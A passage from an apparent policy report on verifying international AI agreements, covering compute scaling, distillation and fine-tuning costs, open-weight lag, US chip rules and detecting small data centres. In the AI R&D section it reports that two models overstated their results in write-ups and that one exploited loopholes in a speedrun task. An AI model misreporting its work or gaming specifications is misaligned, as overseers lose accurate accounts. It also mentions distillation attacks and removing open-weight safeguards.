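gap = *A* × *C*(meek)^(−α) − *A* × *C*(leader)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually shrink too. If α is 0.15, close to a published value, and improvements in hardware and algorithms together multiply each developer's effective compute by 4 every year, the gap widens for about three and a half years. It peaks at 24% of the avoidable error that both developers started with, then falls to 11% by year ten and below 2% by year twenty.

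However, this conclusion depends on using prediction error to measure usefulness, which is a strange choice. A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

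Whether larger models keep providing a benefit on a given task can depend on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch, so using a more expensive model soon brings little further benefit. The other wants the AI to work unsupervised for as long as possible, and keeps benefiting from larger models. Similarly, going from 99% to 99.9% correct raises accuracy by less than one percentage point but cuts the number of errors by a factor of ten. On one standard set of figures, halving the errors takes about 90 times as much training compute.

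The size of the gap between leading and small developers often doesn't matter for an agreement that bans a particular ability. If a model can do a certain kind of harm once it passes a fixed level, a small developer only has to reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are. The gap matters when the outcome depends on who has the better AI, as it may in cyber defence.

### Why efficiency may raise spending on compute

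In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall after R1, a model built on V3, drew wider attention early in 2025. Epoch AI argued in an essay that demand would rise instead, because better methods get more out of each operation and so make a very large training run a better investment. Cheaper AI also makes it worthwhile for businesses to use AI in more of their work.

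The record so far supports the essay. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This does not prove that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have spent even more without it, but it shows that spending does not always fall when algorithms improve.

The longer history of computing is more mixed. The cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then declined as a share once most people had the machines they wanted. According to the essay, AI will probably not follow this pattern if it can replace human workers in many jobs, but spending could level off if AI stalls at the level of chatbots.

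The essay and the meek models argument can both be right. Leading companies may build ever larger data centres while the compute needed to match last year's abilities falls. Inspectors would then easily find the largest sites, but those sites would be a shrinking share of the places where somebody could train a dangerous model.

### Whether AI research speeds up the fall

Algorithmic progress has so far depended on human researchers. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and if these systems can also find better training methods, the compute needed for a given ability could fall faster than any past trend implies.

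Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the strongest evidence for this. In an internal experiment, it compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

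The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI gave one of its models a fairly vague instruction, and the model post-trained a smaller one by itself. This shows that AI can run part of the training process, but not that AI found a way to do it with less computing.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even with prior knowledge of it.

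AI does better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 beat the other models, but it was also the most likely to exploit loopholes in the task. Much of the work of improving training data is similar trial and error, so AI might speed up that part of algorithmic progress first.

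The overall pace of progress matters more here than the amount of code that AI writes, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually good result from one new model to more compute and investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the change was very recent or too small to show in the index.

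Compute may limit how far this can go. AI researchers could keep accelerating their own progress if efficiency more than doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If it less than doubles, the process should slow down. Published estimates fall both above and below this threshold. Ho argues in the Epoch AI survey that they assume too slow a rate of past progress, which makes runaway acceleration look less likely than it should, but also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes it look more likely. He thinks runaway acceleration is less likely than he used to, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the process but not stop it.

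The late-2026 evidence therefore supports the claim that research work has sped up, but it does not yet show that the compute needed for a given ability is falling faster. Whether an agreement could prevent a faster fall depends on how large the experiments behind the improvements need to be. If researchers can discover the important improvements only with large experiments, limits on compute would slow the discoveries. If AI can find them with small experiments, the research could continue on hardware that inspectors have little chance of finding.

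## Fine-tuning and distillation from a finished model

Algorithmic progress lowers the cost of training a model from scratch, but many developers build on an existing model instead. Somebody has already paid to train that model, and a copy costs almost nothing, so the developer pays only for the changes. A violator of an AI agreement could do the same. In one well-known case from 2025, the changes took less than half an hour on 16 chips.

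A finished model is a file of parameters, also called weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, the model is three terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them could hold and run the model. A site with that few chips is much too small for others to find by its size.

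Releasing the weights also spreads the computing over more sites. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, the model from which it made K3.1 Pro, because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations can run and modify Moonshot's open-weight models on their own machines, so the models' popularity no longer depends on how many chips Moonshot has. Smaller models need no data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading models within a year.

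### What fine-tuning and distillation need

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service offered by its developer. *Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It requires access to the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

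The word distillation originally had a narrower meaning. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. Before each token, the teacher gives every possible next token *w* a probability *p*(*w*). The student has its own probabilities, *q*(*w*), and in the original method it learns by reducing

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

where the sum runs over every token the model knows. If the student's developer has only the teacher's written text, the student can learn only from the token that the teacher chose, *w*\*, and the quantity to reduce is −log *q*(*w*\*). Suppose the teacher gives "large" a 60% chance and "big" a 30% chance. The original method passes on both numbers, while the text contains just one of the two words. A developer normally needs the teacher's weights to get the full probabilities, but any customer can get text.

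Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how companies with few chips compete, notes that most people now use "distillation" to mean training on text from another model. The rest of this section uses the word that way too. An endnote in the essay says that DeepSeek used the original method for its distilled models, but DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary training on written examples.

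Developers make most cheap derivatives by combining the two methods, fine-tuning one model on text generated by another. Each method can also be used alone. A developer can fine-tune a model on human-written text without a teacher, or use a teacher while training a student from scratch. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger teacher that was itself still in training. Epoch AI thinks an outsider would struggle to imitate this because it requires far more of the teacher's output.

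Keeping a model closed, meaning that its weights stay private, matters for control because the company selling access can watch for suspicious customers and turn them away, much as a DNA supplier can. Once the weights are public, nobody can screen users this way.

### What published projects cost

Stanford University's Alpaca made the low cost of this approach famous in March 2023. The Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated for less than $500. The training took three hours on eight A100s, the chip that preceded the H100, and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, five student authors preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

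The $600 excludes the cost of training the two models that Alpaca depended on. Meta had used 82,432 A100-hours to train LLaMA 7B, about 3,400 times the 24 used for Alpaca. At the same hourly rate, Meta's training run would have cost around $340,000. The OpenAI model was a descendant of GPT-3, which had cost millions of dollars to train. The comparison also made Alpaca look more capable than it was, because Alpaca had picked up the OpenAI model's style but not all of its knowledge. The Stanford team reported, for example, that Alpaca wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

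In early 2025, a group mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington published s1, a model that writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven H100-hours, which would cost roughly $20 at a rental price of $3 per H100-hour.

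Alibaba had trained the base model, which has 32.5 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Seven H100-hours provide at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the total if the chips run at peak speed throughout. The fine-tuning therefore took less than 1/140,000 of the compute Alibaba had already used.

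The $20 also excludes the work of finding the right examples. The s1 team began with about 59,000 questions and selected the thousand for difficulty, variety and quality. After training on those, the model solved 50% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 37% after training on a thousand picked at random. Training on all 59,000 took 394 H100-hours, and the model then solved 53%. Careful selection saved most of the computing, but the team had to select the questions and run many such experiments to find out what worked.

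DeepSeek's R1 was itself built from a finished model, V3. The company later reported that this step cost about $294,000 in computing. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3, a figure that excludes the earlier research and experiments. News stories that gave $294,000 as the cost of R1 therefore left out nearly all of the cost.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared using R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples contain around 4 billion tokens, 4,500 times fewer than Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. Without R1 or a similar teacher model, a developer would have needed another source for the examples.

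Some derivatives take a lot of compute to make. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which it made by training its K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, nearly as many as it had used to train K2 originally. Epoch AI estimates the compute for the finished model at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which the additional training probably accounts for about half. K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. K2 Thinking, an earlier derivative of the same base model, scored 146, a difference well within the margin of error. But K2.5 could also work with images, which it would not have learned to do well from a few thousand examples.

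| Derived model | New training data | New computing | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 2023 | 52,000 examples | 24 A100-hours | Meta's base model, OpenAI's teacher |
| s1, 2025 | 1,000 examples | 7 H100-hours | Alibaba's base model, Google's teacher, selecting the examples |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 2025 | 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens | About 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each pass through the data | Alibaba's base model, R1 |
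| Kimi K2.5, 2026 | About 15 trillion tokens | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Moonshot's base model, experiments |

The small headline figures leave out the expenses that matter most to somebody who wants to know what AI costs to develop. A violator would not have to pay those expenses, because other people already have. The headline figures are therefore closer to the relevant number for verification, provided that the violator can get a suitable base model and knows how to improve it.

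### How close the derivatives come

Scores from models built on Qwen2.5 show how much the low-compute methods achieve and where they stop working. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth about three percentage points. MATH is a collection of easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science with four-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
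|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base for s1 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples more than doubled the base model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, with some help from a technique that makes s1 reason for longer. DeepSeek used 800 times as many examples, and its model scored 16 points higher than s1 on AIME, or about five problems, but less than 3 points higher on GPQA, a set of science questions. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different teacher models. Still, a thousand examples seem to have produced most of the improvement that fine-tuning could deliver on the science questions.

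The 32-billion-parameter student retained 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The smallest student retained 36% and 47%, and its GPQA score was only slightly better than guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

Derivative models tend to do worst on questions that depend on knowledge. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 45% of AIME problems, fewer than s1, but answered 73% of GPQA questions, far more than s1. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Developers can also train a student model on material that resembles a popular test, and its score then overstates how useful it is elsewhere.

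In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers barely helped, while starting from a bigger base model improved performance.

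One plausible explanation, suggested in the s1 paper, is that the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during its original training, and the thousand examples taught it to use what it had learned. If so, a small project can bring out an ability that is latent in a base model but cannot easily add one that is missing. This would limit what a violator could do with today's open-weight models. It would also mean that cheaply fine-tuned models will become more capable whenever someone releases a better base model, even if fine-tuning methods do not improve.

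Fine-tuning and distillation threaten an agreement more if it bans a narrow ability than if it bans a generally powerful system. s1 achieved good results in mathematics with seven H100-hours of training, whereas Moonshot's attempt at a better general model took about as much compute as the original. Mathematics may be an unusually easy case, though, because the answers are short and a developer can check them automatically. The s1 result is weak evidence about skills that need practice in the physical world, where written examples are harder to collect.

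### How companies with fewer chips keep up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), combined. In an essay, Epoch AI asks how companies with so much less computing stay close to the leaders. They could invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the company with fewer chips more than it helps its rivals.

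Epoch AI doubts that researchers can invent better methods with few chips. A shortage of chips may push them to try riskier ideas, but testing ideas takes compute, and some improvements help most at large scale. The Transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of chips.

Reproducing a rival's method is easier. Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching the protein-prediction program AlphaFold 2, before AlphaFold 2's developers had published most of the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy methods too, and a company that learns a new method on the day its rival releases a model may still need three months to train its own.

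Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mostly helps the company that is behind. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only a few-fold on GPQA. Across a broader set of tests, the American open-weight model Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was one of several reasons. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar performance severalfold, but less than tenfold.

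A comparison using Epoch AI's own data gives a roughly similar result. About six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an estimated eleventh of the training compute. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, six months of progress accounts for a factor of about three, leaving a factor of nearly four for distillation and everything else. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

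Distillation has two further limits. Developers can keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which prevents others from distilling them. Reasoning models also usually need a stage of trial and error on large numbers of tasks, and the student's developer has to supply the computing power for it. A company that relies on distillation therefore still needs a substantial number of chips to stay near the frontier. Someone who only wants to repeat what an open-weight model already does can download that model instead.

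### How long before anyone can download it

How soon a new ability becomes freely available depends on how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. At their releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

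By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's general estimates are similar, at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months for January to May 2026. The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Alexander Barry found that the best open-weight model at the time, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

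Part of the difference comes from timing. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate, so the two figures describe different models. Each figure also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so K3.1 Pro's rose from 64 days to 93 in 29 days. A figure for the day of release will always be lower than an average over several months.

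The subject of the test probably matters more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it comparable to a closed model from June 2026. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so it was about five months behind in cybersecurity but only two on Raschka's general index. Since both gaps are for the same model, they suggest that open-weight models really do lag further in some fields than in others. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

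Even within cybersecurity, the measured lag depends on the length of the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven on long ones that require planning over many steps. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker because it is based on fewer tasks. The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

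A developer's familiarity with a test may also raise its model's score. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the LessWrong forum, estimated that open models trail by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or on very similar ones, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability. If so, Raschka's figure of three months is too short.

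All these estimates also start counting late, from the day a closed model became available or its developer announced it. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers sometimes announce a model but give it only to selected users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind had arrived five months later.

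The evidence therefore supports a delay of roughly two to ten months between when a new AI ability first appears and when it is free to download, depending on the ability and the measure. Even at the longest estimate, governments would have less than a year to agree on a response. The centrifuge, by comparison, took decades to spread from its first developers to most countries that could use it.

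The delay depends partly on whether developers choose to release their models' weights. Chinese companies currently release their best models, but Alibaba has begun to keep its strongest ones closed, and Meta has changed its mind more than once. If every leading developer stopped releasing weights, the gap would start to widen at once. An agreement could require this, and compliance would be easy to check in one respect, since anyone could see a public release. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Further training can undo the safeguards in an open-weight model, and AISI calls the risk of misuse after release "persistent and irreversible".

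### The dispute over distillation

American developers say that some open-weight models keep pace with theirs by learning from them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counts more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

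MiniMax's total could have mattered a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.5 billion tokens. That much data could improve a particular skill, as s1 did with far less, but it cannot explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

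Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has reason to emphasise their dependence on its models. Outsiders also cannot check most of its evidence, which comes from its own account records. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

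These documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains. A joint November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asserts that much of that progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Epoch AI is more cautious. It estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which leaves much of the progress to be explained by the Chinese companies' own research. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models.

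American AI companies complained to the authorities about distillation attacks in September 2026, and China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The companies have also been improving their defences, apparently with some success. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and that one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

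A finished model is useful to a company that cannot get what it needs to build a new one. Z.AI was in that position, so it built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and released it in late November. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

### The chip-access rule of November 2026

The US government has meanwhile tried to limit the computing that Chinese companies can use. For years, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

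Under the rule, as summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that chips sent there may end up elsewhere.

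The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. It applies to groups of data centres that work together as well as to individual sites, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by dividing the work. Outsiders can readily detect 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the limit is less than a tenth of that, so enforcement depends on companies' records of their customers and would be hard to do with satellites.

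People who spoke anonymously to The Business Times said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both companies have an interest in how Washington perceives the rule, and nobody can yet observe its effects.

Slower releases might lengthen the open-weight delay. Suppose Moonshot made all the leading open-weight models and each was two months behind when it came out. With a release every six months, the delay would grow from two months to eight before the next release, and average five. With a release every twelve months, it would grow to fourteen, and average eight. In practice, other companies would release models in between, including Amazon and the French company Mistral, which the rule does not target. But each new Moonshot model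 might be further behind at release if the company had fewer chips for training.

The rule treats chips and weights very differently. It formally repeals most of a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce and that would have controlled exports of some AI model weights. That leaves American policy focused mainly on the equipment for making new models, which governments may be able to track. This policy may slow the arrival of better open-weight models, but it will have almost no effect on people who modify existing ones, since s1 used 16 H100s, about a fiftieth of the limit.

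## Finding data centres as they get smaller

Governments can enforce a limit on AI computing only if they know where the chips are. Many proposals for AI agreements list ways to find them but do not specify how small a site can get before those methods stop working. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines this limit. It concludes that inspectors could probably keep control of chips they already know about, however small the sites become, but that unknown sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

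### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that somebody must monitor any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors then have three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips.

Monitored chips are the easiest to handle. The paper assumes a system in which every chip sits in a known facility with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun a declared job to check that the chips did what their owner said. If doubts remain, they can switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. Because inspectors watch each chip, this works about as well when a violation needs 100 chips as when it needs 100,000. It becomes more expensive as the number needed falls, because more owners then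 have enough chips to commit a violation.

Inspectors can start counting new chips at the few very large factories that make them, but they have no such starting point for undeclared chips. To find those, they have to notice that a building differs from its neighbours. A smaller data centre differs less, and more ordinary buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first verification task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. If it fails, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

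Finding hidden capacity gets the least attention in existing proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into 15 kinds for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for new chips and 8 for finding hidden capacity. Two of the eight proposals have no policies for finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other two tasks.

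### What a site looks like at each size

From above, a data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and sites with 100 need only ordinary air-conditioning units.

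| Site size in H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power | Detectability if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Between the figures above and below | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | No distinctive outside feature |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who gave a 70% confidence interval for the larger sites and thought they had probably missed some, particularly in China. Searching for 0.1-megawatt sites instead of 10-megawatt ones multiplies the number of candidates by between 8 and 90. This understates the problem, because the counts include only buildings already identified as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States alone has millions of medium-sized commercial electricity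 customers, and they think a steady load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among them.

Large sites are also hard to identify from electricity use alone, because a utility can see that a customer uses 10 megawatts without knowing what for. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. But few of these sites look like data centres from above, so utility records and satellite images together narrow the search more than either does alone.

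Who can use each method matters as much as how well it works. A government can photograph a rival's territory by satellite without permission, but it needs access to the rival's airspace to fly over it and help from the rival's utilities to read its electricity records. Governments that distrust each other therefore rely mainly on satellites, the method most affected by a site's size.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000.

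### How firm the 10,000 figure is

The figure rests mainly on a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites is a small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method's real limit could be anywhere in that range. More effort might also reveal smaller sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

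Intelligence agencies can combine images with informants, intercepted messages and records of purchases. American analysts seem to have found Natanz from images and purchase data. Nobody outside the agencies knows how small a data centre they could find this way.

The strongest evidence for a lower limit comes from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which examines what a government could find in its own country if it trusted the readings from its electricity grid. The smallest cluster in the study has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would allow without registration. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes.

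Parshall relies on two features of such a cluster. The first is simply the amount of power it uses. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so this test alone rules out 84% of them. The other is how steady the use is:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Most businesses close at night, and their load factor (average power use divided by peak use) is typically about 0.5. A cluster that trains a model around the clock has a load factor close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit, compared with the around 30,000 inspections the American workplace safety agency carries out each year. The 796 buildings were not a representative sample, but a national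 model of commercial buildings gave an even smaller share.

Utilities already find electrical loads of tens of kilowatts. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

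This contradicts Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a 100-kilowatt load can't be distinguished from those of ordinary customers. Parshall's evidence is better because it comes from measuring how steady real buildings' loads are, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten reason from the number of businesses that run refrigerators or telephone equipment all night. But Parshall's method needs detailed readings from the utilities of the country being searched. A government could use it to enforce an agreement on its own companies, while a rival government would have to trust the readings. Neither study explains how countries such as the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

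The smallest data centre that can be found therefore depends heavily on who is looking. If a site isn't hidden, an outsider with satellite images can detect it down to around 10 megawatts. A government with good data from its own grid can perhaps detect one of 25 kilowatts, which is 400 times smaller.

As AI chips become more efficient, a data centre can do more computing with the same amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the number of operations AI chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If the smallest site that satellites can reveal stayed at 10 megawatts, a site of that size would hold about ten times as much computing power after five years. Outsiders would then miss much more powerful sites than before.

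A site near the limit already has enough computing power to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Parshall assumes that an H100 in training performs about 790 trillion operations a second, 40% of its peak. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about nine days to do the training, and 1,000 about twelve weeks. The calculation leaves out failed experiments and the skill of Moonshot's staff. Even so, satellite searches for large buildings would already be inadequate for an agreement that had to prevent anyone from training a model of that kind.

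### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of data centres, partly because outsiders cannot be sure of detecting every worrying site. The chips come from some of the largest and most complicated factories in the world, even when they end up at a small site.

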